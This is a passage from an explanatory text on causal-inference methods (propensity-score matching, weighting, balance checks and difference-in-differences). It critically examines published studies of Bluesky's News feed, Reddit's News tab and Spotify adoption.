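One remedy is a caliper, a limit on how far apart two matched users' scores may be. Stuart reports a common suggestion of 0.25 standard deviations of the logit score. In the example, a caliper would leave 200 light pairs and 200 heavy pairs, giving an estimate of 2 minutes. But this would exclude 600 heavy users, so the estimate would describe a group that is half light, while the people who chose the feed are mostly heavy. The other remedy is to use comparison users more than once. This keeps all the exposed users, but each heavy comparison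 user would be matched to four exposed users on average, so a few unusual comparison users could sway the result.

The order in which the software forms pairs can also change the estimate, as *Instability of estimation results based on caliper matching with propensity scores* explains. Researchers can repeat the matching in many random orders and report the range of estimates.

**Stratified matching** divides users into groups, or strata, with similar scores. It then compares exposed and unexposed users within each stratum and averages the differences:

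effect on the exposed = Σₖ (n₁ₖ / n₁) × (Ȳ₁ₖ − Ȳ₀ₖ)

Here n₁ₖ is the number of exposed users in stratum k, n₁ is the total number of exposed users, and Ȳ₁ₖ and Ȳ₀ₖ are the average outcomes of exposed and unexposed users in that stratum. The example used two strata. Stuart reports that five strata remove at least 90 per cent of the bias due to the characteristics in the score, and that large samples may allow 10 to 20 strata. Stratifying uses far more of the data than pairing, but people in the same stratum can still differ.

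**Inverse-probability weighting** keeps everyone and changes how much each person counts. To estimate the effect on the exposed, researchers give each exposed user a weight of 1 and each comparison user a weight of

e / (1 − e)

Light comparison users get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and heavy ones get 0.8/0.2 = 4. The 800 light users then count as 200 and the 200 heavy users as 800, the same mix as in the exposed group. Their weighted average is 52 minutes, 2 minutes below the exposed group's 54. To estimate the effect on all users instead, researchers weight exposed users by 1/e and comparison users by 1/(1 − e).

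Weighting uses all the data, but it works badly when scores are close to 0 or 1. For example, a comparison user with a score of 0.99 counts as 99 people. Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but introduces some bias. A doubly robust estimate combines weighting with a model of the outcome, and is unbiased if either the score or the outcome model is correct. *Propensity Score Matching in Non-Interventional Studies* notes that experts now often recommend weighting and doubly robust methods, and that nearest-neighbour matching with a caliper can also work well, particularly in smaller datasets.

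Matching can also be used to estimate the effect of recommending a particular item. In *Causality-Aware Neighborhood Methods for Recommender Systems*, Sato, Singh and colleagues (2020) estimated whether someone would have bought a recommended product anyway by looking at similar users who did not get the recommendation. They chose matching because weights based on small probabilities made estimates unstable. In *A Causal View for Item-level Effect of Recommendation on User Preference*, Cai, Feng and colleagues studied how recommending one item changes the chance that a user likes another. Popularity changes over time, so they divided the records into short periods and matched users with similar features within each period.

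### The dispute over propensity-score matching

The best-known criticism of pairing people by propensity score, made by King and Nielsen (2019) in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, is that people with the same score can be very different. For example, a new user who posts constantly and a long-standing user who rarely posts might both have a score of 0.5.

Matching people on propensity scores imitates an experiment that assigns each person by coin toss, which balances the groups only on average. Exact, coarsened exact and Mahalanobis matching imitate a better experiment, in which researchers first pair similar people and then toss a coin within each pair.

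King and Nielsen argue that tightening the caliper can even make the groups less alike, which they call the propensity score matching paradox. Once all the remaining pairs have nearly equal scores, the small differences in score have little to do with people's characteristics, so dropping the worst pairs amounts to dropping people at random. For example, if the exposed and unexposed groups each contain one man and one woman, they are perfectly balanced by sex. If a researcher then drops one person at random from each group, half the time the two who remain are a man and a woman.

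They demonstrated it with simulated data in which the true effect was 2. At each caliper width they fitted 512 different regression models and kept the largest estimate, to imitate a researcher who hopes for a big effect. As the caliper tightened, the potential bias with propensity scores fell at first and then rose sharply, while with Mahalanobis matching it kept falling. They also reanalysed two published studies, on civic education in Kenya and on foreign aid and conflict, and in both the imbalance grew as soon as they began to tighten the caliper.

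Wan (2024), in *Propensity Score Matching*, replies that the extra imbalance is due to chance, since the exposed group may be slightly older in one sample and slightly younger in the next. Wan drew 5,000 simulated samples and found that the average difference between the groups stayed close to zero with any caliper of 0.2 standard deviations or less. Tightening the caliper further only made the differences vary more between samples, because fewer people remained. King and Nielsen's measures of imbalance are always positive, so differences in opposite directions don't cancel out. *Examining the Efficacy of Coarsened Exact Matching as an Alternative* (2026) raises the same objection. Wan adds that picking the largest of 512 estimates would give a biased answer even in a randomised experiment.

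Tightening the caliper does not push the estimate in any particular direction, as Wan argues. But as King and Nielsen point out, a researcher has only one sample, and a chance imbalance in it can make the estimate wrong. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by choosing the outcome model in advance and not tightening the caliper once the groups are balanced.

How much the dispute matters depends largely on sample size. With n people in each group, the typical chance difference in a characteristic is about √(2/n) standard deviations, which is 0.14 for 100 people and 0.005 for 80,000. King and Nielsen agree that propensity-score matching is easier to justify in very large samples, and they say their results do not necessarily apply to stratification or weighting. Their criticism is therefore a weak objection to studies of whole platforms, where systematic differences between users are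 the bigger worry.

### Checking overlap and balance

Overlap means that users with the same characteristics could be found both exposed and unexposed:

0 < P(W = 1 | X) < 1

Estimating the effect on exposed users requires only that every kind of exposed user has unexposed counterparts. Researchers usually check this by plotting the scores of the two groups. If some exposed users have no counterparts, researchers can drop them or guess their outcomes without exposure from people unlike them. Dropping them is usually safer, but the estimate then applies only to the exposed users who remain. Stuart suggests defining the cutoff by one or two plain characteristics where possible. "Accounts that post fewer than 50 times a day" is easier to understand than "accounts with scores below 0.93".

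Balance means that the groups look alike after matching. The usual check is the standardised mean difference for each characteristic:

d = (x̄₁ − x̄₀) / √((s₁² + s₀²) / 2)

x̄₁ and x̄₀ are the groups' averages, and s₁ and s₀ are their standard deviations. In the example, 80 per cent of exposed users and 20 per cent of comparison users are heavy users, and the standard deviation is 0.4 in both groups. The standardised difference is therefore 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 before weighting and 0 afterwards.

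Stuart recommends dividing the difference in means by the same standard deviation before and after matching, so that a change in spread does not look like an improvement in balance. Researchers should also compare squares and combinations of characteristics, because groups with the same average age can have very different numbers of teenagers. If the outcome analysis uses weights, the balance check should use the same ones.

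Significance tests are a poor way to check whether the two groups are similar, because their results depend on sample size. Randomly discarding comparison users can make a significant difference disappear without making the groups any more alike.

Experts disagree about how small the differences should be. Wan gives 0.1 as the usual rule of thumb, while *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) describes 0.20 as perhaps the most common. Stuart's limit of 0.25 is for studies that then adjust for the remaining differences by regression. *Pseudo P-values for Assessing Covariate Balance in a Finite Study Population* (2024) describes a common procedure that allows up to two unbalanced characteristics, or about 5 per cent of them if there are many.

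A single limit for every characteristic makes little sense, because some matter more than others. If the outcome rises by b standard deviations for each standard deviation of a characteristic, a remaining difference of d biases the estimate by roughly

b × d

A difference of 0.2 in how often people already posted could seriously distort a study of posting, while the same difference in a characteristic unrelated to posting would do little harm. *Evaluation and comparison of covariate balance metrics in studies with time-dependent confounding* (2024) reports simulations in which large imbalances in characteristics that barely affected the outcome caused only low or moderate bias.

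Researchers should look at the outcomes only after these checks. Stuart recommends combining matching with regression, which can adjust for small remaining differences. Because the groups are already similar, the estimated effect depends less on the choice of regression model.

### The Bluesky news study

In *The Hidden Toll of Social Media News*, Pal and colleagues used stratified propensity scores to test whether contact with Bluesky's News feed affects wellbeing. They started with 148,680 users who had engaged with the feed or its posts and 2,221,748 who never had. As in their study of language, they used engagement as a proxy for exposure, gave comparison users placebo start dates, and matched users on 520 characteristics from at least 30 days before the start date.

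The characteristics included posts per day, time on Bluesky, 500 common phrases, and the frequency of various types of words. They also included five scores for language typical of depression, anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and loneliness. The researchers produced these scores with software trained to distinguish posts in Reddit forums such as r/depression and r/lonely from posts on other subjects.

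A machine-learning model estimated each user's propensity score from these characteristics. Pal and colleagues divided the scores into ten equal-width strata and dropped three that had fewer than ten users in one of the groups. They also excluded people who had never posted, had less than 30 days of history before the start date, or were inactive after it. The methods section reports final groups of 83,711 exposed and 81,345 comparison users. The abstract swaps these numbers, but they are so close that this makes little difference to the results.

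Matching reduced the largest standardised mean difference from 1.34 to 0.21, and the number of characteristics with a difference above 0.15 from 16 to 4. The average difference fell only slightly, from 0.042 to 0.037, probably because most of the 520 characteristics were phrases that few people in either group used.

The researchers then compared the two groups' posts after the start date.

| | Exposed group | Comparison group | Ratio | Difference in standard deviations |
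|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression score | 0.74 | 0.49 | 1.51 | 0.86 |
| Anxiety score | 0.55 | 0.41 | 1.36 | 0.47 |
| Stress score | 0.66 | 0.51 | 1.28 | 0.46 |
| Loneliness score | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.59 | −0.70 |
| Posts a day | 1.15 | 0.38 | 3.01 | 0.12 |
| Comments a day | 2.04 | 0.28 | 7.20 | 0.17 |
| Quotes a day | 0.78 | 0.02 | 39.56 | 0.07 |

Pal and colleagues conclude that following news strains people emotionally but also connects them with others. They acknowledge that the design does not establish causality and that the scores are not clinical assessments.

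### How far to trust the news results

The balance figures still give some cause for concern. The largest remaining difference, 0.21 standard deviations, is within Stuart's limit of 0.25 but above the usual 0.1 and the researchers' own limit of 0.15. It is also about 40 times the typical chance difference for groups this large, so Wan's defence of chance imbalances does not apply. A rule that allows 5 per cent of characteristics to fail would have passed the groups even before matching, when only 16 of 520 (3 per cent) failed, although one of those differed by 1.34 standard deviations.

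Standardised differences can also hide large gaps in activity, because a few people post so much that they inflate the standard deviation. After the start date, exposed users posted three times as often as comparison users, but the difference was only 0.12 standard deviations. The same gap before that date, with a similar spread, would have been within the 0.15 limit. Comparing medians or logarithms as well would reveal such a gap.

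This especially weakens the findings on activity, because the researchers again compared levels after exposure, not changes. They do not list earlier rates of quoting and commenting among the characteristics they matched on. Exposed users may have quoted far more all along, and quoting a news post was one way to be counted as exposed. Before matching, exposed users averaged 95 quotes over their whole records, and comparison users averaged 4. The 40-fold difference in quoting is therefore weak evidence that the feed increased quoting.

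The depression result is harder to explain this way, because the researchers did match on earlier depression scores. Even if those scores were the worst-matched characteristic and the whole difference of 0.21 carried over, it would account for only about a quarter of the 0.86.

It is also unclear how the researchers combined the strata. They say they calculated a ratio within each stratum and then averaged the seven. But for all 21 outcomes, the published ratio equals the exposed group's overall average divided by the comparison group's, allowing for rounding. An average of seven ratios would rarely match so closely. If the overall averages ignore the strata, some of the original selection bias may remain, just as pooling light and heavy users in the example brings back the 26-minute gap. Publishing the results for each stratum would settle the question.

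The estimate also covers only 56 per cent of the 148,680 people who engaged with news. Those who remained after the exclusions had been on Bluesky for at least a month and stayed active after their start date, so the results do not cover newcomers or people who left. If news upset some readers so much that they stopped using Bluesky, excluding them would make the feed look less harmful than it was. Pal and colleagues do not report how many people each exclusion removed, so readers cannot judge how much this matters.

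The mood scores may partly measure what people write about. Someone who isn't depressed will still use words like "death", "afraid" and "lost" when discussing a war or layoffs, and those words also appear in posts about depression. That could also explain why loneliness scores fell, since posts about public events rarely resemble posts about having no friends. Exposed users wrote "I" slightly less often and "they" much more often, which fits a change of subject at least as well as a decline in mood.

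How much people write could also affect the scores. The researchers combined each person's posts into one text before scoring it, and exposed users posted three times as often. Longer texts repeat more words, which may be why the study's largest difference, 0.99 standard deviations, was in how often people reused words. The depression scores might also be sensitive to length. Researchers could test both explanations by running the software on news headlines alone, and by scoring the same number of words from each person after removing posts about the news.

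Pal and colleagues also compared types of engagement. Within the exposed group, each bookmark of a feed was associated with a rise of 0.046 in the depression score, about 15 times the rise for each comment. They suggest that collecting feeds is worse for people than discussing the news. But someone can comment hundreds of times and bookmark the News feed only once, so one bookmark and one comment are not equal amounts of engagement. The feed's 1,314 bookmarks came from at most 2 per cent of the matched exposed users. Users chose whether to bookmark it, and matching exposed with unexposed users does not make those who bookmark resemble those who comment.

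Finally, matching on a month or more of past behaviour does not account for why someone starts following the news in a particular week. A person whose employer announces layoffs may start reading the news and writing anxious posts at the same time. Placebo dates help with events that affect everyone, such as an election, but not with events in one person's life. Pal and colleagues cite earlier research showing that distress can lead people to consume more news. Matching on posts from the few days before exposure would catch some of these cases. Researchers could also compare people who started following news with people who started following a different feed in the same week, since both groups were changing their habits.

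## Comparing changes over time with difference-in-differences

Both Bluesky studies compared the two groups only after the start date. Difference-in-differences instead compares how much each group changed, which removes any gap between them that stays constant over time.

Suppose a platform gives some of its users a news feature. The share of these users who comment on news rises from 10 per cent in the month before the launch to 13 per cent in the month after. Among users without the feature, the share rises from 9 to 10 per cent.

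| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed group | 10% | 13% | 3 points |
| Comparison group | 9% | 10% | 1 point |
| Difference | 1 point | 3 points | 2 points |

Comparing the groups after the launch gives 3 points, but 1 of those points was there beforehand. Comparing the exposed group with its own past also gives 3 points, but the comparison group's rise suggests that 1 of them would have come anyway, perhaps because it was a busy month for news. Removing either error leaves 2 points:

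effect on the exposed = (Ȳ₁,after − Ȳ₁,before) − (Ȳ₀,after − Ȳ₀,before)

Ȳ₁ is the exposed group's average outcome and Ȳ₀ is the comparison group's.

### Parallel trends

The estimate is correct if both groups would have changed by the same average amount without the exposure. This assumption is called parallel trends:

E(Y_after(0) − Y_before(0) | W = 1) = E(Y_after(0) − Y_before(0) | W = 0)

Researchers can observe the right-hand side but not the left-hand side, because after the launch they see only Y(1) for exposed users. *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis* (Ham and Miratrix, 2022) shows that if the two sides differ, the estimate is wrong by exactly that difference. In the example, if commenting among exposed users would have risen by 2 points without the feature, the feature's true effect is 1 point.

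Under this assumption, a characteristic is a confounder only if it differs between the groups and is related to how the outcome changes. Suppose the exposed users are younger, and younger people always comment more. The age difference doesn't bias the estimate if it adds the same amount to the gap in commenting before and after the launch. But it does cause bias if an election campaign begins at the time of the launch and draws in younger people faster than older ones.

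Whether trends are parallel also depends on the scale. In the example, the exposed group's share grew by a factor of 13/10 = 1.30 and the comparison group's by a factor of 10/9 = 1.11. The ratio of these factors is 1.17, an effect of about 17 per cent. Parallel trends on the difference scale would put the exposed group at 11 per cent without the feature, while parallel trends on the ratio scale would put it at 11.1 per cent.

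Here the two assumptions give nearly the same result because the groups started at similar levels. If the exposed group had gone from 20 to 24 per cent and the comparison group from 5 to 6 per cent, the effect would be 3 points on the difference scale and zero on the ratio scale, since both groups grew by a fifth. Trends can be parallel in both points and percentages only if the groups start at the same level or neither would have changed without exposure. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results and explain why they expect equal changes on it.

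Many studies estimate the effect in points and then divide it by the exposed group's earlier average. In the example, this gives 2/10 = 20 per cent, which is easy to mistake for the ratio-scale effect of 17 per cent.

### Regression and event studies

With many users and months, researchers usually estimate the effect by regression:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + τ (Postₜ × Dᵢ) + εᵢₜ

Yᵢₜ is the outcome for user i in month t. The term αᵢ covers everything about the user that stays fixed, and λₜ covers everything that affects all users equally in that month. Dᵢ is 1 for exposed users, Postₜ is 1 after the launch, and εᵢₜ is whatever remains. The coefficient τ is the estimated effect. Economists call this a two-way fixed effects regression. With two groups, two periods and one launch date, it gives the same 2 points as the table.

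An event study replaces τ with a separate coefficient for each month:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + τₜ Dᵢ + εᵢₜ

Each τₜ is the gap between the groups in that month minus the gap in a reference month, usually the last one before the launch. Researchers plot these coefficients with their confidence intervals. If the groups were moving in parallel before the launch, the earlier coefficients should be close to zero. This pattern supports the parallel trends assumption but doesn't prove that the trends would have stayed parallel without the launch. The later coefficients show whether the effect grows or fades.

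Difference-in-differences also assumes that people do not react before the exposure begins. *Decomposing Triple-Differences Regression under Staggered Adoption* (2023) states this as a requirement that changing a person's future treatment must not change their past outcomes. Someone who plans to subscribe to a music service next month may stop buying songs now, which lowers the baseline and makes the later rise in listening look larger. If researchers know roughly how early people might react, they can move the baseline earlier, for example to before the platform announced the feature.

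Standard errors also need to account for repeated records from the same user. Someone who comments a lot in May will probably comment a lot in June, so twelve monthly records from one person hold less information than one record from each of twelve people. Ordinary standard errors treat the records as independent, which tends to make estimates look too precise. Standard errors clustered by user allow for any pattern of correlation among each user's records.

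### The Reddit News tab

In June 2018 Reddit added a News tab to its iOS app but not to its Android app or website, saying it planned to offer the tab on other devices later. The tab shows popular posts from a fixed list of news communities, without personalising them. Moehring (2022), in *News Feeds and User Engagement*, treated the launch as a natural experiment and assumed that, without the tab, commenting by iOS and Android users would have followed the same trend.

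Reddit's public data do not record which phone people use. Moehring inferred it from RedditMobile, an official community where people give feedback on the apps and often tag their device. This identified 12,419 iOS users and 13,710 Android users. Moehring dropped 247 people whose posts indicated both devices, along with a few whose device was known only because they had discussed the News tab.

The study covers June 2017 to December 2018, and its main outcome is whether a person commented in a given type of community in a given month. The tab's 2018 list of communities was not public, so Moehring used the 54 communities on the tab in August 2021 and grouped them into categories such as politics and technology.

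Moehring removed two groups of communities where parallel trends were unlikely to hold. The first was technology communities about Apple or Google, because owners of different phones would use them differently. The second was cryptocurrency communities, because a surge of interest in late 2017 affected iOS and Android users differently.

Before weighting, commenting in non-news communities followed clearly different trends in the two groups. Moehring used coarsened exact matching to correct this. For each of the first six months, Moehring coded whether each person had commented anywhere on Reddit as a yes-or-no variable. Six of these variables allow only 64 combinations, so Moehring could match people exactly and weight the Android users to have the same mix of commenting histories as the iOS users.

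Moehring did not use the six months before the launch for matching. The weighted groups remained similar in those months too, which is better evidence that they were comparable than their similarity in the months used for matching.

For the event study, Moehring tested jointly whether all the coefficients before the launch were zero. With twelve earlier months, the probability that at least one 95 per cent interval would miss zero by chance is 46 per cent if the months are independent. The joint test showed no significant difference in trend before the launch for news as a whole (p = 0.26) or for any category.

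#### Results

The tab raised the monthly probability of commenting in any of the news communities by 0.54 percentage points, or 3.3 per cent. Most of the increase was in politics, technology and business. The paper's introduction gives rises of 23.8, 13.8 and 84.0 per cent for these categories, while its results section gives 21.8, 15.7 and 80.5 per cent. For politics, the figure in the results section matches the rest of the data, since an increase of 0.72 percentage points on a base of 3.3 per cent is 21.8 per cent.

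The business figure looks large because only 1.4 per cent of the people in the sample commented in a business community at any time in the study. The tab mostly led people to comment a few times a month and turned few into heavy commenters. The effects lasted for the six months that Moehring followed, varying somewhat from month to month.

The launch came a few months before the US midterm elections, which could have affected political commenting. Moehring therefore repeated the analysis for five political communities that the tab did not include, and found effects close to zero. The election could still have drawn iOS users to the featured politics community in particular, but there is no obvious reason why it would.

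Moehring also reports that people's commenting became more diverse. The main measure is Shannon entropy:

−Σₖ sₖ ln(sₖ)

Here sₖ is the share of a person's comments in category k. Entropy is zero when all of a person's comments are in one category and highest when they are spread equally across all categories. Entropy rose by 8.4 per cent across news categories and by 15.9 per cent across five groups of publishers ordered from left-leaning to right-leaning. These increases were 2.7 and 12.2 per cent, respectively, of the largest possible with the same number of comments.

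Moehring concludes that feeds without personalisation can help to counter filter bubbles, in which people see only what they already agree with, but the evidence is fairly weak. A person who makes one comment has an entropy of zero, and a second comment in another category raises it to 0.69, so entropy tends to rise whenever people comment more. In politics, the tab increased commenting on articles from left-leaning and moderate publishers, with no clear change for right-leaning ones. Left-leaning publishers already received over half of the comments.

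#### How far the results reach

People who give feedback on an app are unusually keen users. The people in Moehring's sample who commented during the study averaged 866 comments, compared with 92 for all Reddit commenters. About 60 per cent of them had commented on news, compared with 19 per cent of all Reddit commenters.

The estimates may therefore be too high for ordinary iOS users, who are less likely to notice a new tab or comment on its content. Consistent with this, the effect in politics, technology and business was larger for people who had commented on Reddit in the year before the launch than for those who had not. Moehring reasonably argues that very active users matter in their own right because they supply much of the content, but this does not show that other users respond in the same way.

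The data also exclude people who read the tab without commenting, and they don't show who opened it. The estimate is therefore the effect of offering the tab to iOS owners, which is probably smaller than the effect on those who used it.

Selecting people through RedditMobile could also distort the comparison. Moehring included people who posted there after the launch as well as before, and more than a third of the sample made no comments during the study period. People who post in RedditMobile are active on Reddit at that time, so if iOS users tended to post there in late 2018 and Android users in 2020, the iOS group would have looked more active after the launch even if the tab had no effect. The near-zero results for political communities outside the tab make this less likely. Plotting the dates of the RedditMobile posts by phone type would show whether the two groups posted there at different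 times.

Moehring clustered the standard errors by user, which accounts for chance differences between people but not for events that affected only one type of phone, such as another change to the iOS app in the same months. Reddit kept updating its apps, so Moehring ended the analysis six months after the launch. Extending it to a full year gave similar results, except that Android users began to comment more outside news.

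Some findings depend on the choice of sample and period. In April 2022, four months before this version, Moehring circulated a draft with a looser rule for inferring which type of phone people used. It counted people with no tag of their own as iOS users if they had replied to a post about the iOS app.

| | April 2022 draft | August 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| iOS users | 19,127 | 12,419 |
| Android users | 18,274 | 13,710 |
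| Months followed after the launch | 12 | 6 |
| Commenting in politics | +19.6% | +21.8% |
| Commenting in technology | +17.3% | +15.7% |
| Commenting in business | +106.0% | +80.5% |
| Commenting in entertainment | +7.0% | No clear change |
| Quality of the added comments | Lower in politics and technology | Similar to existing comments |

Both versions found increases in politics, technology and business. The increase in entertainment appears only in the draft, where entertainment was the one category in which the groups' earlier trends differed (p = 0.05). The finding on quality also changed. In the draft, the share of people who posted a politics comment with more downvotes than upvotes rose by 36 per cent, a larger relative rise than for well-received comments. The later version found no reliable difference between the two. Neither conclusion about quality deserves much weight.

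### Matching before comparing changes

Moehring's study combines matching with difference-in-differences, as many others do. The parallel trends assumption then has to hold only among people with the same matched characteristics, which is often easier to believe. Ham and Miratrix find that matching on stable characteristics, such as age, generally reduces bias. Matching on earlier values of the outcome can reduce bias or introduce it.

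The danger is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose two groups of users read for an average of 60 and 40 minutes a day, and neither average ever changes. Within each group, half of the variation in a month's reading comes from lasting differences between people and half from chance. The 60-minute group then gets a new feed that has no effect.

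A researcher who wants similar groups picks people from both who read for 50 minutes in the month before the launch. Those from the 60-minute group were 10 minutes below their group's average. Half of that shortfall was bad luck, so the next month they drift back to 55. Those from the 40-minute group were 10 minutes above their average, and they drift back to 45. The groups were equal before the launch and are 10 minutes apart after it, so the feed appears to add 10 minutes. Without matching, the estimate would have been correct:

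(60 − 60) − (40 − 40) = 0

When trends are parallel, the false effect in this simple case is

(gap between the groups) × (1 − r)

where r is the reliability of the earlier outcome, the share of its variance that reflects lasting differences. In the example this is 20 × (1 − 0.5) = 10 minutes. Matching on several months of outcomes makes the bias smaller, because chance variation partly averages out. If each month's chance variation is independent, the average of six months has a reliability of 6/7, and the false effect falls to about 3 minutes.

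Matching on earlier outcomes can still be the better choice if trends are not parallel. Suppose that the gap between the groups would have widened from 20 to 40 minutes without the feed. Unmatched difference-in-differences would then be wrong by 20 minutes. With matching, the error is 40 × (1 − r), which is also 20 minutes if r is 0.5 but only 8 minutes if r is 0.8. Ham and Miratrix show that, when a single unobserved trait drives the gap, matching does at least as well if and only if

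r ≥ 1 − |1 − s|

where s is the gap before the launch divided by the gap that would have existed afterwards. If trends are parallel, s is 1, and matching can be as good only with a perfectly reliable measure. Researchers cannot observe s and usually cannot measure r directly, though several months of earlier data allow a rough estimate of both. Ham and Miratrix tried this on a study of Missouri schools where test scores were already falling before the head teacher left. They concluded that matching on earlier scores had probably reduced the bias.

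The previous section's advice to match on earlier outcomes still holds for studies that compare only outcome levels after the launch. In the reading example, a raw comparison after the launch would be wrong by 20 minutes, and matching would halve the error.

#### The dispute over earlier outcomes

The health policy researchers Daw and Hatfield drew attention to this bias in 2018. According to Garrido's account of the debate that followed, Andrew Ryan responded with results in which matching on earlier outcomes reduced bias. Daw and Hatfield then ran further simulations and traced the disagreement to how people came to be exposed.

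If the exposed and comparison groups come from different populations, matching on the earlier outcome tends to select unusual members of each group, whose outcomes then move back towards their own group's average. This applies to iOS and Android owners, because people do not choose a phone based on how much they commented on Reddit last month.

If everyone comes from one population and people become exposed because of a recent high or low outcome, their outcomes will drift back toward the average even without matching. Suppose users average 50 minutes of reading a month, and those who happen to reach 70 in one month try a new feed. If half the variation is chance, their reading will fall to about 60 minutes the next month even if the feed does nothing, and an unmatched analysis will wrongly attribute a drop of about 10 minutes to the feed. Comparison users who also reached 70 would fall back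 in the same way, so matching removes the error.

A feed that people choose for themselves may involve both situations. Keen readers are more likely to try it, and more likely to do so in a month when they are reading more than usual. Comparing estimates with and without matching is a sensible precaution, and *Difference-in-differences and matching on outcomes* (2019) recommends reporting both. It also warns that a test of earlier trends on the matched sample does not reliably show whether matching worked, because matching makes the groups look alike in the months that the test examines.

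Moehring's design deals with this problem better than most. If people had been matched on a lucky or unlucky spell, the groups would have started to drift apart in the six months left out of the matching, but the weighted groups did not. The estimates without weights were also largely similar.

### Users who start at different times

Reddit launched its tab for all iOS users at once, but people who choose a feed start using it on different dates, a pattern called staggered adoption. For years, many researchers handled this by replacing Postₜ × Dᵢ in the standard regression with a variable that becomes 1 once a user starts. The resulting estimates can be badly wrong if the effect changes over time.

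Suppose everyone would read for 10 minutes a day without a new feed. The feed adds 2 minutes a day in a person's first month and 6 minutes a day in the second. Two groups of equal size start using it a month apart.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early starters | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Late starters | 10 | 10 | 12 |

Between months 1 and 2, early starters gain 2 minutes and late starters gain nothing, so difference-in-differences correctly gives 2. Between months 2 and 3, late starters gain 2 minutes from the feed, but early starters gain 4 because their effect is still growing. Using early starters as the comparison group therefore gives 2 − 4 = −2. The standard regression averages the two results and gives an effect of zero, although the feed increased everyone's reading.

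Goodman-Bacon showed that this happens in general. As *Two-stage differences in differences* (2022) explains, the regression estimate is a weighted average of every possible comparison between two groups and two periods. Under parallel trends, it mixes the effects with changes in those effects over time. The regression tends to understate effects that grow and can overstate effects that fade. The problem disappears if the effect is the same for everyone and appears at full strength immediately.

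Adding people who never use the feed reduces the error but does not remove it. With a third group of the same size that stays at 10 minutes throughout, the regression gives an effect of 2 minutes, while the correct average is (2 + 6 + 2)/3 = 3.3 minutes. The estimate is too low because the regression gives no weight to the early starters' 6-minute effect in month 3.

The correction that Callaway and Sant'Anna proposed in 2021 is to estimate a separate effect for each starting group g and each period t, which they write as ATT(g, t). Without anticipation, it is

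ATT(g, t) = (change from period g − 1 to period t in group g) − (the same change among people who have not started by t)

In the example, this gives an effect of 2 minutes for early starters in month 2. In month 3, only the people who never start are left to compare with, and the estimated effects are 6 minutes for early starters and 2 for late starters. Researchers can then average these effects in whatever way suits their question. *Treatment Effects in Staggered Adoption Designs with Non-Parallel Trends* (2023) describes two common ways. One averages by time since starting, which produces an event study, and the other averages across all exposed groups and periods. Averaging by time since starting gives an effect of 2 minutes in the first month and 6 in the second.

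People who were already using the feed when the data begin have no baseline. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026) drops these groups because the parallel trends assumption does not generally identify the effect on them, and they are not a useful comparison group without further assumptions.

For the comparison group, researchers also have to choose between people who never start using a feed and people who have not started yet. People who never start may be quite unlike those who do. Later starters probably have more in common with early starters, but they may already be changing in the weeks before they start, and the comparison group shrinks as more of them start.

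### Adopting Spotify

*Changing Their Tune* (Datta, Knox and Bronnenberg, 2018) applies these methods to music streaming, where people choose both whether and when to start. It measures how people's listening changed after they began to use Spotify. The data are the listening histories of about 4,000 people, taken from a service that records what its members play on more than 100 devices and programs, including iTunes and Spotify. This made it possible to distinguish new listening from listening that had moved to Spotify from another program.

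People counted as new Spotify users only if the records showed at least 45 days without any Spotify use. This left 507 people who started using it during the 62-week study and 1,471 who never did. The new users had previously played more songs but fewer different artists than those who never started, and they were about two years younger on average.

To make the groups more alike, Datta and colleagues estimated a propensity score from twelve weeks of listening before the study period. They then formed 448 pairs of people with similar scores whose records began and ended at similar times. Their regression estimated separate effects for the first two weeks after adoption, the following weeks up to week 24, and later weeks.

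| | First two weeks | Weeks 2 to 24 | Week 25 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs played per week | +132% | +63% | +49% |
| Different artists per week | +62% | +31% | +32% |
| Plays on iTunes | −21% | −27% | −28% |

Spotify replaced some listening on other programs, but total listening rose. New users also spread their plays over more artists, and a smaller share of the artists they played were among the 100 most popular in their region.

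Datta and colleagues tested parallel trends by giving each adopter a false start date halfway through the weeks before the real one. None of the 22 outcomes showed a significant effect at the false date. They analysed the logarithm of the number of plays, which assumes that plays would have changed by the same percentage in both groups without adoption, and got similar results with plain counts.

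#### Whether the timing biases the results

The main weakness, as with the Bluesky feeds, is that people chose when to start using Spotify. Someone with a long new commute might have listened to more music even without Spotify, which could explain part of the 132 per cent jump in the first two weeks. The 49 per cent rise after six months is harder to attribute to a passing burst of interest, but a lasting change such as a new commute could still explain some of it.

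Matching could not account for such events, because Datta and colleagues measured everyone's habits before the study began, almost a year before some people started using Spotify. The test with false start dates does not detect them either, since a change that happens when someone starts using Spotify would not appear in earlier data.

Datta and colleagues also compared early adopters of Spotify only with people who adopted it later. If people who choose Spotify differ in some hidden but lasting way from those who don't, this comparison should give a different result from the main analysis. The results were almost the same: the effects on the logarithm of the number of different artists were 0.47 in the first two weeks and 0.26 up to week 24, compared with 0.48 and 0.27 in the main analysis. Datta and colleagues conclude that hidden differences do not bias their matching. This conclusion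 is too strong, because whatever prompted the early adopters to start had not yet happened to the later ones, so the two groups could still have differed when the early group adopted.

The check is more useful for a problem it was not designed to solve. The study's standard regression combines people with different start dates. Because the effect on listening fades over time, using earlier adopters as a comparison for later ones could overstate the later adopters' gains. The three separate time windows and the large group of people who never adopted already limit this bias. Comparing early adopters with people who had not yet started avoids most of the rest, and the similar result suggests that the error is small.

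Datta and colleagues' results on variety may also be biased because they exclude weeks in which a person played nothing, about 11 per cent of the total. If Spotify led people to play a little music in weeks when they would otherwise have played none, those weeks would count for adopters but not for similar people without Spotify. The average number of artists would then understate the increase in variety.

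#### What the study shows about recommendations

Even if the estimates are accurate, they describe the effect of Spotify as a whole. Subscribers could play any of about 30 million songs at no extra cost, and they also got playlists and recommendations. Datta and colleagues think the lower cost of trying new music explains much of the change, but say they cannot use their data to separate its effect from that of features such as personalised recommendations.

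Spotify made important improvements to its recommendations in the last 16 weeks of the study, and introduced its personalised Discover Weekly playlist less than two weeks before the data end. Leaving out the final weeks gave similar results, so these improvements cannot account for the rise in listening, though earlier and simpler recommendations could still have contributed.

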